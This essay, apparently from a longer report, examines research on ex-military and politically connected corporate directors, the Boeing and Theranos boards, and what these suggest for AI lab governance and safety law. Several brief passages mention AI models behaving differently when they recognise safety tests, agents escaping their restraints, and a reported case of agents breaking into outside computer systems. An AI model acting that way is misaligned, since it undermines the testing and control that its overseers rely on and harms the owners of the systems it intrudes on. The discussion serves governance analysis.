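(7.0 − 7.4) ÷ (0.50 − 0.30) = −2.0 percentage points.

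Dividing is necessary because most of the men in both groups would have made the same choice in any year, so the difference between the groups understates the effect on the men who served because of the draft. But dividing also multiplies every other difference between the groups by five. If something else caused 0.1 of the 0.4-point gap, the true effect would be −1.5.

Age is the obvious alternative explanation. In any given year, a chief executive born in 1933 is older than one born in 1940, and older executives may invest less whether or not they served. Benmelech and Frydman adjusted only for whether an executive was above or below the median age of 57, which removes just part of the age difference. This may be why the estimated fall in investment is 42 percent in the Korean War comparison, about five times the ordinary estimate. It is believable that investment fell, but not by that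 much. The comparison is of little use for studying fraud because the fraud data start in 1994, when few of these men still ran companies.

The military draft also doesn't randomize which companies hire veterans. A cautious company may prefer a chief executive who seems cautious, and it would have invested little under anyone. The best solution would be to compare the same company under veteran and non-veteran chief executives, but too few companies switched between the two. The two economists did find that companies that hired a veteran had not already been cutting investment, and if anything had been investing slightly more than others in their industry.

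### Aggression and obedience

Psychologists might not have predicted this. Benmelech and Frydman discuss research that links military service to aggressiveness, overconfidence and risk-taking. One study they quote, a survey of 526 combat veterans of the Second World War, deserves little weight. It named risk-taking as one of the main traits of decorated heroes, and was led by the food psychologist Brian Wansink. A journal later retracted another of his papers on veterans of that war, about their shopping habits, after complaints about the validity of its findings, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Food Researcher Retracts Fourth Study Due to No Empirical Support* (2017). The other studies do not depend on his data.

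Evidence from companies partly agrees with the psychologists' work. In *Overconfidence and Early-life Experiences*, Malmendier, Tate and Yan found that chief executives with military experience pursued more aggressive policies, including more debt. Their summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance describes these executives as veterans of the Second World War. Many of the veterans in *Military CEOs* served later, and perhaps a peacetime posting does not have the same effect as a world war. *Military CEOs* found lower debt, but that finding is fragile because it lost statistical significance when the economists left out people who had served more than six years. The two studies conflict much less over investment and fraud than over debt.

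Obedience might explain the fraud result better than caution does. Koch‐Bayram and Wernicke (2018), in *Drilled to obey?*, argue that the armed forces train people to follow rules and that the habit lasts. HEC Paris' *Why Atypical CEOs Have An Edge* puts their sample at 1,265 chief executives. Those who had served were less likely to appear in fraud cases brought by the SEC or to backdate stock options. An option lets an executive buy shares later at the price on the day the company granted it, so falsely dating the grant to an earlier day when the price was lower makes the option worth more.

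The backdating evidence is particularly useful because it comes from suspiciously well-timed option grants rather than from SEC cases. Political ties seem to soften SEC enforcement, so a shortage of fraud cases against veterans could mean either that they were honest or that they were protected.

Koch‐Bayram and Wernicke also found that the link between military service and good conduct was stronger under tougher board oversight. Perhaps people used to obeying orders behave best when someone is clearly in charge of them. If so, an ex-military chief executive would be a poor substitute for an attentive board at an AI lab. Obedience also helps only where there are rules to obey, and the labs write many of their own safety rules.

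### Directors and the dismissal of chief executives

A chief executive can influence how a whole company behaves. In *Looking for a Trustworthy CEO?*, Brooks recounts that US tax officials told the accounting professor Lillian Mills about companies that cooperated with audits under one chief executive and became difficult within a few years of getting another. A director has far less influence over daily conduct, but a board can replace the chief executive, so dismissals are a sensible place to look for the effect of ex-military directors.

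Pavićević and Keil (2025), in *The role of military directors in holding the CEO accountable*, studied 865 listed US manufacturers from 2010 to 2020. They counted outside directors who had served in any branch of the US armed forces, the National Guard or a foreign equivalent, and a little more than a quarter of the companies had at least one. Kanebridge News' *CEOs Face More Accountability When a Board Member Has Military Experience* reports how likely boards were to dismiss the chief executive of a company whose return on assets was two standard deviations below its industry's average:

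| Ex-military directors | Probability of dismissal |
|---|---|
| Whole sample | 2.1 percent |
| One | 2.9 percent |
| Two | 3.9 percent |
| Three | 5.2 percent |

Among 1,000 badly underperforming companies, boards would dismiss 21 chief executives on average, 29 if each board had one ex-military director, and 52 if each had three. The relative increase is large, but even with three such directors, about 95 percent of the chief executives would keep their jobs. The figure for three may also reflect the statistical model more than data from companies that had three. Each additional director raises the probability of dismissal by about a third, and standard models of rare yes-or-no outcomes assume a roughly constant multiplier of this kind.

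Pavićević and Keil suggest that soldiers get used to answering for results and holding others to account, so they blame poor performance on the chief executive where other directors might blame the market. Kanebridge News reports that the researchers interviewed 20 directors with military backgrounds, who placed a high value on personal accountability and were more inclined to hold formal evaluations. In *Research* (2025), an article for managers, the two professors put the number of interviewees at more than 30, with experience on the boards of nearly 50 listed companies between them. The interviews make the explanation more plausible, but people tend to describe themselves as holding others to account. It is also possible that boards which already wanted to be strict chose veterans.

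The effect disappeared when the chief executive also chaired the board. Long tenure or a large shareholding did not protect a chief executive in the same way. The chair normally sets the agenda and runs the meetings, so a director who wants to discuss the chief executive's failings needs the chair's cooperation. According to the Strategic Management Society's summary of the study, directors raised this problem in the interviews, and the researchers then went back to the data to test it.

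The summary also reports a stronger effect when ex-military directors sat on the nominating committee, which usually selects candidates for the board. A committee seat may matter at AI labs too, although OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee decides on models, not on who runs the company. OpenAI also has a separate chair, Bret Taylor, so the study gives no reason to expect the effect to disappear there.

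### Weak and powerful chief executives

Cai, Hasan and colleagues (2021), in *Military Directors, Governance and Firm Behavior*, reached a similar conclusion about dismissals using their own large dataset. At companies with independent ex-military directors, forced departures of chief executives were more closely tied to performance. These companies also overpaid their chief executives less and did less earnings management (adjusting accounts to make profits look better). Since politically connected companies tend to have worse accounts, the accounting result would distinguish former soldiers from other connected people.

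*Military experience and subsequent effectiveness as a director* (Liu, Hou and Main, 2024) adds evidence on openness from listed companies in 46 countries between 1999 and 2016. When a company had an ex-military director, its share price moved more independently of the market and responded to news faster. Liu, Hou and Main infer that the company was releasing information about itself sooner, and they use changes in the number of people with military experience to support a causal reading. But they also found more informed trading, which can happen when some investors know things that others do not, so faster prices are weaker evidence of openness than a count of companies' disclosures would be.

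Evidence on pay is contradictory. Li and Rainville (2020), in *Military veterans on the board and executive compensation*, found that boards with a larger proportion of ex-military independent directors paid their chief executives more. Definitions could explain part of the disagreement, because Cai and colleagues' result concerns excessive pay rather than the level of pay. But Li and Rainville interpret their result as a sign of weak monitoring. They found that the link with high pay was stronger where the chief executive was more powerful. Powerful chief executives were also more likely to appoint ex-military directors, a selection effect that the other studies need to account for.

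Ramsey and Li (2024), in *Military independent directors and merger activity*, found that companies with a greater proportion of ex-military independent directors completed fewer and smaller merger deals, mainly where the chief executive was weak. Together with the disappearing effect on dismissals, this suggests that ex-military directors mainly restrain weak chief executives. One possible reason, which none of the studies tests, is that military training teaches people both to hold subordinates to account and to respect whoever is in command, and a director may see a dominant founder as the commander.

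On growth, the studies of directors roughly agree with the study of chief executives. Besides the smaller mergers, Li and Rainville (2021), in *Do Military Independent Directors Improve Firm Performance?*, found that companies with ex-military independent directors spent less on research and development and had a lower market value relative to their assets. If investors are right about those companies, the caution reduces their value. Alternatively, slow-growing companies may appoint more veterans.

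### Having served and having been a general

Most of this research is about people who spent three years in the military in their twenties, and AI labs do not recruit such people. The chief executives in *Military CEOs* had served for fewer than four years on average. Only 1.6 percent of those with a known length of service had stayed for ten years or more, and less than 5 percent had reached the rank of major or higher. A general like Paul Nakasone is several ranks above major and has spent most of his working life in the armed forces.

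Benmelech and Frydman found that the lower spending on investment and research came from executives who had served four years or less. For those who had served longer, the effects were significantly smaller and indistinguishable from zero, although longer service might be expected to strengthen the habits the military instils. Benmelech and Frydman found this puzzling, and suggest that a longer career may also make people more aggressive. The data included few long-serving executives, so the result is poor evidence that generals are bold, but it doesn't support the idea that they are more cautious than lieutenants.

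The draft comparison has a similar limit. Its estimate is credible because it measures the effect of service on men who served only because of the draft. Those men least resemble a general, who chose the career, stayed in it for decades and won a long series of promotions.

Retired generals also bring contacts that a former lieutenant lacks. Benmelech and Frydman worried that companies might hire career officers to win military contracts, and showed that their main results held when they excluded those officers. Excluding them is good practice in a study of habits, but it removes much of what distinguishes a retired general. Cumming and colleagues found that military hires were associated with much larger defence contracts when the person had held high rank. A general's habits might make a lab more careful while the contracts give it a reason to hurry, and a study that counts everyone who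 served would mostly miss the effect of the contracts.

High rank may even make a director worse at monitoring. Generals are used to briefings that several layers of staff have prepared, and chief executives present bad news to boards in the same way. Some generals learn to see through such briefings, while others come to rely on them. High rank does not guarantee close scrutiny. The retired general James Mattis, for example, sat on the board of Theranos, a blood-testing company whose founder defrauded investors.

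To find out how generals differ, researchers would have to separate directors by rank and length of service, then compare the same companies before and after those directors joined. KPMG has already identified retired generals and admirals on the boards of large companies, but there are probably too few for precise estimates of rare events such as dismissals.

### From financial results to technical safety

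The directors in Pavićević and Keil's study acted on return on assets, which every listed company reports and which they could compare with that of competitors. A director who sees profits two standard deviations below the industry's average knows that something is wrong. AI safety has no comparable measure. If a model fails 3 percent of its safety tests, a director has to ask how hard the tests were and whether the model behaved differently because it recognised them. Without those answers, the director cannot tell good performance from bad, and being strict is not much help.

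Former soldiers' close monitoring of management could even reduce safety at a lab whose board judges its chief executive mainly on growth. Suppose the chief executive delays a model by three months for further testing and a rival takes the customers. The lab's results then fall behind its competitors', and the research suggests that ex-military directors would be more likely than others to hold the chief executive responsible. A chief executive who expects this has a reason to release on time rather than test further.

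Some of the habits the interviewed directors described would carry over to AI labs more easily than the dismissals. Pavićević and Keil recommend assigning responsibilities precisely, reviewing decisions afterwards as military units do, and agreeing on a "no surprises" policy under which the chief executive tells the board about possible problems even if they seem minor. A lab could apply all three to its models, for instance by naming the person who must stop a release when a test result crosses a set limit and by reviewing every case in which an agent escaped its restraints. Habits of obedience should help most with limits a lab has already written down, because a former soldier does not need to be an engineer to notice that managers have ignored one.

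Strict accountability can make staff less open, though. If they expect someone to lose a job whenever a test goes badly, they may run fewer tests or describe the results more gently, and the board would see a better safety record while learning less. To be as strict as the military without this side effect, a board could punish late reporting more severely than the fault itself.

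## Boeing and Theranos: boards with many former officials

Court cases sometimes reveal what directors asked managers and what managers told them, because shareholders can obtain board papers and prosecutors can call directors as witnesses. Such records exist for Boeing, whose 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, and Theranos, a start-up that sold unreliable blood tests. Both companies had well-known former officials on their boards. Both cases are well known because the companies failed, so they can show how a connected board might miss a danger, but not how often connected boards do.

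### Boeing's directors before and between the crashes

Boeing listed 13 directors in January 2018, nine months before the first crash (Boeing 2018). Four had held senior public posts: Kenneth Duberstein as White House chief of staff, Admiral Edmund Giambastiani as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Susan Schwab as US Trade Representative, and Caroline Kennedy as ambassador to Japan. When Kennedy joined, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said her experience would strengthen the board's oversight (Boeing 2017).

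Duberstein, who also worked as a lobbyist, probably had the most influence of the four. He had been a director since 1997 and was lead director from 2005 to April 2018. A lead director heads the independent directors when the chief executive also chairs the board, as Muilenburg did. The board also had some knowledge of aviation. Duberstein's successor, David Calhoun, came from a private equity firm but had earlier run General Electric's aircraft engine business (Boeing, 2018), and another director, Lawrence Kellner, had run Continental Airlines.

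The first 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and the second in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. Twelve days before the second crash, Boeing nominated Nikki Haley, a former governor of South Carolina and ambassador to the United Nations, to its board. Its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, praised her "diplomatic, government and business experience" (Boeing, 2019). Haley resigned after less than a year because she opposed Boeing's request for federal aid during the pandemic. Her resignation contrasts with research on banks, which suggests that connected directors can make a rescue more likely.

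### What the board lacked

The two crashes killed 346 people. The 737 MAX tended to pitch up because of where its engines sat, and Boeing had added software to push the nose down. The software relied on a single sensor, so one faulty reading could trigger it. Boeing had not adequately explained the software to pilots or regulators.

Shareholders sued the directors in Delaware, where Boeing is incorporated. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), the judge's ruling on whether the case could go ahead, described a board with no formal way of overseeing aircraft safety. None of its five standing committees had safety among its written duties. The audit committee handled risk in general but concentrated on financial risk. From the development of the 737 MAX until its grounding in 2019, that committee never mentioned the aircraft's safety or asked for a presentation on it.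 John Briggs, who had left the board in 2011, said the board had no tools for overseeing safety.

Managers also did not have to report to the board regularly on safety, so directors heard about it when managers chose to raise it. After the first crash, the directors did not demand more safety reporting. They first discussed the crash together more than three weeks later, on an optional call.

A committee that looked mainly for financial risks would have had trouble spotting the safety risk at Boeing. US aviation regulators cited the company for 20 safety violations between 2000 and 2020, but the fines ranged from $6,000 to $13 million. In a 2015 settlement that Zurn called unprecedented, Boeing agreed to pay $12 million, with up to $24 million more if it failed to improve. The $12 million was about 0.01 percent of that year's revenue. An accountant could reasonably have ignored such a small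 sum without asking, as an engineer might have, what the violations had in common.

Zurn also wrote that many seats were long-term and "awarded to political insiders or executives with financial expertise". She took this account from the shareholders' complaint and the documents it relied on, and a judge at that stage of a case assumes that the shareholders' allegations are true. Her statement is therefore not a finding, though people often repeat it as one. The directors objected in their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* that she had seen only a partial record. The case then settled, so neither version was tested at trial.

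Investors' advisers disagreed about which directors to blame. Before Boeing's 2020 annual meeting, ISS (2020) recommended voting against four long-serving directors, two of them former officials (Giambastiani and Schwab) and two businessmen. Glass Lewis (2020) supported all four and opposed only Kellner, the former airline executive.

### The duty of oversight

Directors of Delaware companies have a duty to try in good faith to learn whether their company is obeying the law. Lawyers call a claim that directors breached this duty a *Caremark* claim, after a 1996 case. Shareholders can win by showing either that the directors never set up any system for reporting on a central risk, or that they had one and knowingly ignored its warnings.

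In both situations, directors are liable only if they acted in bad faith, meaning that they knew they were not doing their job. Even extreme carelessness isn't enough. The claim also belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to sue. To take that decision away from Boeing's board, shareholders had to show that a majority of its members faced a substantial likelihood of liability. Few plaintiffs manage this, but Zurn held in 2021 that Boeing's shareholders had done so for both kinds of failure. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing* (2021) places her decision among recent cases in which product safety failures exposed independent directors to personal liability.

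A board of diplomats meets this duty if it sets up a safety committee, reads its reports and responds in good faith, even if no member understands the reports well enough to tell a sound design from a dangerous one. The duty applies mainly to breaches of law. Courts give directors wide freedom over business risks, such as how many aircraft to build each month, so the duty is weakest where regulators have written few rules.

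### Safety after the settlement

Boeing's insurers paid the company $237.5 million to settle the case. ISS's *Investors await Boeing 737 MAX settlement* called the settlement one of the largest of its kind and noted that the directors were fully insured. The directors did not have to admit negligence, according to NDTV (2021). They therefore suffered some embarrassment but paid nothing themselves, which is a weak deterrent for anyone who can easily find another board seat.

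The other terms changed how the board worked:

- An independent Aerospace Safety Committee, which Boeing had first set up in August 2019, would oversee the safety of its products and receive regular reports.
- At least three directors would have experience of aviation, engineering or product safety.
- Different people would serve as chair and chief executive. Boeing's *2018 Proxy Statement* (2018) had already put a shareholder proposal for an independent chair to a vote before the crashes.
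- For five years, an ombudsperson would hear employees' concerns about safety and about interference with those who certified aircraft on the regulator's behalf, as Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation* explains.

Boeing kept appointing former senior officers. Giambastiani, a submariner trained in nuclear propulsion, was the safety committee's first chair. The new directors included John Richardson, a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, and Stayce Harris, a retired Air Force general who had also flown airliners. Their military careers involved operating dangerous machinery, which makes them more like safety engineers than ambassadors.

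In January 2024, less than two years after the court approved the settlement, a panel that filled an unused exit blew off a nearly new 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. Boeing workers had removed four bolts to open the panel for a repair and had not put them back. Nobody working on it that day had experience with these panels, and nobody recorded the removal or inspected the work afterwards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then audited Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems and identified 97 alleged breaches of FAA rules.

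Shareholders sued again, before the same judge. This time the records described a board that paid a lot of attention to safety. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, wrote that directors had discussed aircraft safety at every meeting, and that the safety committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024 and within a day of the 2024 accident. She dismissed the case because the directors had received many reports of general problems, which she called yellow flags, but no clear warning that required them to step in. The shareholders had also accused the board of setting an irresponsibly aggressive production schedule, but Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) notes that the directors had agreed to slow production for the sake of quality and safety.

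The court asked only whether the directors had acted in bad faith, so winning the case doesn't mean that the oversight worked. For example, managers told the audit committee in 2022 that some employees were wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete. A year later they reported that the problem was "steady" despite new training and tools. Zurn regarded this as a risk that managers were working on, and legally she may well be right. But a more demanding board could have asked why a year of work had achieved so little. It could also have paused production until the figures improved; Boeing did pause production for quality checks after the accident.

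Comparing the two periods is not a fair test of whether expertise helps, because too much else changed. Boeing lost many experienced workers in the pandemic, and regulators watched it more closely after the crashes. But the later period shows that serious manufacturing failures can still happen under a board with experts, a safety committee and plenty of reports.

### The Theranos board

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and claimed that its small machine, the Edison, could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood. The Edison could run only a few tests, and not reliably. Theranos used other manufacturers' machines for most of its tests without telling the public. By 2014 its outside directors included the following people.

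| Director | Former public post |
|---|---|
| George Shultz | Secretary of State, Treasury Secretary and Labor Secretary |
| Henry Kissinger | Secretary of State |
| William Perry | Secretary of Defense |
| Sam Nunn | Senator; chair of the Armed Services Committee |
| Bill Frist | Senate majority leader; also a heart surgeon |
| William Foege | Head of the Centers for Disease Control; also an epidemiologist |
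| Gary Roughead | Chief of naval operations; retired admiral |
| James Mattis | Head of US Central Command; retired Marine general |

Frist and Foege knew medicine, but none of the eight was a specialist in laboratory testing. A specialist would probably have asked the company to take blood from 100 people, divide each sample between the Edison and a standard machine, and see how often the results disagreed. A layman can think of this test too, but may not realise how important the company's answer is, or notice when managers describe a different test instead.

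The directors' reputations may also have discouraged others from checking. An investor who saw two former secretaries of state on the board could easily assume that somebody had examined the machine, and directors could assume the same about one another. Shultz joined in 2011, and several of those who followed were his colleagues at Stanford's Hoover Institution. If each of them relied partly on the judgement of those already there, the presence of eight famous directors was much less reassuring than if each had investigated separately.

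A lack of technical knowledge explains less at Boeing. Calhoun and Kellner knew aviation, and Giambastiani came from a part of the Navy known for its strict safety rules. Yet all three served for years on a board that had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. Whether a board assigns responsibility for overseeing safety may matter more than how many experts it has.

### What Mattis knew

At Holmes's criminal trial in 2021, Mattis testified that as a director he had no idea that Theranos wasn't using its own equipment for its tests, or that the equipment did not perform as well as he had been told, KTVU's *Former Secretary of Defense James Mattis testifies in Theranos trial* reports. He had visited the company's headquarters in 2013. He saw the Theranos analyser there but none of the commercial machines that two former employees said did most of the testing, according to MassDevice's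 *Former defense chief James Mattis testifies in Elizabeth Holmes federal fraud trial*.

According to Dark Daily, Mattis said he and other directors were surprised to find out about those machines in 2015. By then he had been on the board for about two years. He stayed until late 2016, when he learned he would be nominated as Secretary of Defense.

Mattis's finances suggest that he believed in Theranos, although a former director has an obvious reason to tell a jury that managers deceived him. O'Brien and Iyengar report in *Former Defense Secretary James Mattis invested $85,000 in Theranos* that he had put that sum into the company. Theranos also paid him $150,000 a year, though he testified that he would have served for nothing. Even with his own money at risk, he did not discover how Theranos ran its tests. A director who trusts the chief executive has little reason to look for evidence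 against her, even when he has invested in the company.

His fellow director Shultz had a source of information that did not depend on Holmes. Shultz's grandson Tyler worked at Theranos and told him in 2014 that its tests were unreliable, but Shultz believed Holmes. Regular reports from managers would not have prevented this mistake, because Shultz received the warning and rejected it. An outside expert who reported to the whole board might have had a better chance of persuading the directors.

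Directors who believed the warnings could not have dismissed Holmes, because she controlled almost all the votes, but they could have resigned publicly or gone to the regulators. Holmes also chaired the board, as Muilenburg did at Boeing until October 2019. Ex-military directors had no detectable effect on CEO dismissals at companies where the CEO chaired the board.

### Access to the armed forces and regulators

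Mattis's contacts could have helped Theranos more than his oversight did. He met Holmes in 2011, while commanding US forces in the Middle East, and thought a portable blood test could help wounded soldiers. He wanted a pilot project to see whether it worked.

Army Lieutenant Colonel David Shoemaker, whose job included making sure military medical research followed Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, doubted that Theranos could use its machine on soldiers without the agency's approval. In 2012 he asked the FDA about the company's plans. Holmes complained to Mattis, who asked his staff how to overcome the obstacle. They eventually agreed on a limited study using leftover blood samples, but Theranos never began it.

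According to emails described in Court TV's *Former US defense secretary testifies in Holmes fraud trial*, Mattis was still pressing for a test in a war zone in March 2013. CBS News reports that he retired soon afterwards and joined the board a few months later. While seeking clearance for the appointment that July, he wrote that the armed forces might become a customer, but probably not soon or on a large scale.

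He intervened while he was still in uniform, so his efforts are evidence of a serving general's influence rather than a director's. They also achieved little, because even as a four-star general he could not get the machine past the questions of an officer several ranks below him. He testified that, to his knowledge, the armed forces never deployed it, although Holmes had told investors that it was in use in Afghanistan. His presence on the board may have made that false claim easier to believe.

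The pilot project Mattis wanted would itself have been a safety check, so it is also unfair to describe him as simply trying to get around one. A properly run comparison with standard machines would probably have exposed the Edison's faults years earlier. But soldiers would have borne the risk if doctors had used the Edison's results to treat them before anyone had made that comparison.

There is little sign that the former officials on Boeing's board won it lenient treatment over the 737 MAX. In 2021 the company reached an agreement with the Justice Department over a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA staff who evaluated the aircraft. A company doesn't need political contacts to withhold facts from a regulator. Boeing could also reach the White House without a former official. After the second crash, its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, telephoned President Trump to say that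 the aircraft was safe. The United States grounded it the next day, later than most other countries. Another well-connected director may add little access for one of the country's largest exporters.

### Would other directors have done better?

Boards without prominent former officials have failed in much the same ways. In 2015 three people died after eating ice cream from Blue Bell, a family-run company in Texas. Blue Bell's board, like Boeing's, had no committee for safety and no regular process for hearing about it, and in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed shareholders to sue. That ruling, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, provided the standard that Zurn applied to Boeing in 2021.

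Expert directors can fail too. The board of Clovis Oncology, a drug company, had considerable expertise in its field, but in another 2019 case a Delaware judge found it plausible that the directors had ignored signs that managers were overstating how well a cancer drug worked in a trial. The directors could presumably understand the results better than a general could, but they also had a strong interest in the drug's success because the company had no products on the market.

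Theranos's connections did not protect it from penalties either. After The Wall Street Journal exposed its problems in October 2015, the federal agency that oversees medical laboratories found that its California laboratory was putting patients in immediate jeopardy. In July 2016 the agency revoked the laboratory's certificate and banned Holmes for two years from running a laboratory. The SEC charged her with fraud in 2018, and a jury convicted her of defrauding investors in January 2022. The connections might have delayed these penalties, but a former employee's complaint prompted the laboratory inspection, and nobody has shown that regulators had held back before then.

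These counterexamples weaken the case against former officials but don't settle it, because the companies involved also became known through their failures. To estimate the effect of connected directors, researchers would have to choose companies before anything went wrong, record who sat on each board, and match connected companies with unconnected ones of similar size that faced the same hazards and regulators. They would then count serious failures in both groups.

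In Wang's data on large Pentagon contractors, about 80 percent of the yearly observations came from companies with a connected director. Even if these directors had no effect, about four in five scandals among large contractors would still occur at companies that had one. The former officials on Boeing's board are therefore much less surprising than they look. Theranos's board was more unusual, and the right comparison would be with the boards of other private medical start-ups that had raised similar sums.

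Serious failures are also rare, so the study would have to be large. Suppose that an unconnected company has a 1 percent chance of one each year and that connections double it to 2 percent. With the conventional standards (an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the 5 percent significance level), the number of yearly observations needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² = 2,300.

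With 100 companies in each group, that would take 23 years, and longer if a company's risk in one year resembles its risk in the next. Researchers could get answers sooner by counting smaller events such as regulatory violations, but connected companies might have fewer of these on record only because inspectors are lenient with them. Researchers would also need a way to count the cases in which a former official stopped a bad product by asking an awkward question, since these cases seldom end up in court.

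## What the evidence predicts for AI labs, and where labs differ

In other industries, politically connected directors seem to bring government contracts and protection from officials, and former soldiers seem to watch managers more closely. At an AI lab, these effects could push a decision about releasing a model in opposite directions, so it helps to put them into one sum. A board that cares only about the company should delay a release when

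fall in the chance of a serious failure × the company's loss from one > cost of delay.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delay for more testing costs a lab $2 billion in lost sales. The testing would cut the chance of a $120 billion failure by two percentage points, which is worth 0.02 × $120 billion = $2.4 billion to the lab. That is more than the lost sales, so the lab waits. The table adds the effects of a connected director one at a time, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

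| Situation | Value of delay | Cost of delay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No connected director | 0.02 × 120 = $2.4 billion | $2.0 billion | Wait |
| A connection shields the lab from 30 percent of the loss | 0.02 × 84 = $1.68 billion | $2.0 billion | Release |
| The director's expertise raises the cut to three points | 0.03 × 84 = $2.52 billion | $2.0 billion | Wait |
| Delay also forfeits a $0.6 billion government contract | 0.03 × 84 = $2.52 billion | $2.6 billion | Release |

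Expertise could raise the cut if, for example, the director made managers use the extra weeks for harder tests or insisted that they fix the problems they found. But if a connection removes a share *s* of the loss, expertise must make the testing more effective by at least *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) to keep the value of delay from falling. If the connection removes 30 percent of the loss, the testing must become at least 43 percent more effective. The invented director improves it by 50 percent, from two points to three, which is only just enough.

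These figures leave out harm to outsiders that the lab never pays for. If the same failure would also cost other people $160 billion, reducing its probability by two percentage points is worth $3.2 billion to them, but the lab doesn't count that benefit. So a lab can follow the rule correctly and still release a model that everyone else would want it to hold back.

Real boards don't decide by this rule, and a director may care about outsiders for their own sake. The rule is useful mainly because it shows where a director could affect the decision: the size of the risk, the lab's share of the loss, and what the lab loses by waiting.

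### Four predictions

If the findings from other industries carry over, we should see the following at AI labs.

1. A lab that gains a connected director will win a larger share of the government's AI work than it did before. It would count against this if the share stayed flat or fell, or if it had been rising just as fast before the appointment.
2. Officials will treat connected labs more softly than other labs after similar incidents. It would count against this if connected labs faced the same orders, demands for information and penalties, or harsher ones.
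3. Directors from the military and intelligence agencies will give more attention to security, meaning theft of models and attacks by outsiders, than to loss of control, meaning a model that acts against its developer's wishes. It would count against this if such a director's committee held back a model over loss of control, or if its published work gave that danger equal weight.
4. Connected directors will monitor managers more closely, but only where they have real power on a committee. It would count against this if managers kept serious incidents from such a committee without consequences, or if directors without a committee seat achieved just as much.

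The prediction about government work has the best support. Much of the evidence for softer treatment is about campaign donations and lobbying, and much of the evidence for closer monitoring is about people who were not generals.

No study of companies supports the prediction about security. It is an inference from the careers of generals and intelligence chiefs, and it shouldn't apply to every connected director. Paul Christiano's government job and research were about AI systems escaping human control, so he should have the opposite effect at OpenAI.

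### How much safety law is there to soften?

Officials can be lenient only if they have rules to enforce. By late 2026 Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of American and foreign rules up to June 2026, describes an administration that opposes state regulation and prefers voluntary testing. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. An executive order in June invited labs to give security agencies early access to their models but gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

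That could change. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state laws. Democrats have since won both chambers of Congress, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres.

The states have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. These laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and their main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The state rows in the table come from KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), and the last row comes from the European Commission and WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's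 publication.

| Place | What the largest labs must do | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Nothing specific to frontier safety; testing is voluntary | None |
| California | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
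| Illinois, from 2027 | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| European Union | Assess and reduce systemic risks; notify the Commission of the most advanced models | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

California's law makes labs write a safety plan and report on it. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that no state rule sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release, and that a separate law on outside audits leaves them voluntary. In September Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to draw up recommendations by 16 November on compulsory checks and emergency shutdown.

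The law also has gaps. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not apply when OpenAI's agents broke into outside computer systems, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, called that a mistake. A lab can escape a penalty for an incident the law doesn't cover without help from a friendly official.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and model access from labs, require them to reduce risks, fine them, and in serious cases have a model withdrawn. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, who represents AI companies, had found the supervision "very cooperative" until then. By November the Commission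 was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and what they had changed in response, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

European officials still have plenty of room to be lenient. They prefer to start with a dialogue and use their formal powers only if it fails. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a company can offer commitments during this dialogue, and that the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Competition law has a similar procedure, which ends an investigation without a finding that the company broke the rules. Accepting commitments can reduce a risk faster than years of litigation would, but it leaves a lot to negotiation. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several campaign groups and researchers complained that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about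 themselves.

### What protection would be worth

Fines make up so little of the sum that protection from them can hardly change a decision. If a failure led to a $1 million fine in California, cutting the chance of it by two points would save the lab $20,000. Europe's ceiling is much higher. At the rate of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, 3 percent of a year's turnover would be

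0.03 × 4 × $16.96 billion = $2.0 billion.

Even so, reducing the chance of a $2.0 billion fine by two percentage points is worth only $40 million, or 2 percent of the hypothetical cost of delay.

The $120 billion loss in the example would have to come mostly from customers who leave, lawsuits, and government orders that stop a lab from selling. A connection that shielded the lab from 30 percent of that loss would save $36 billion. To save that much, a director would have to do something like persuade officials not to restrict a model or persuade Congress to limit lawsuits, because getting a fine reduced would not be enough. The finding that influential companies paid less after officials had caught them, which comes from mining and air pollution, is therefore weak evidence about release dates at AI labs under current American law.

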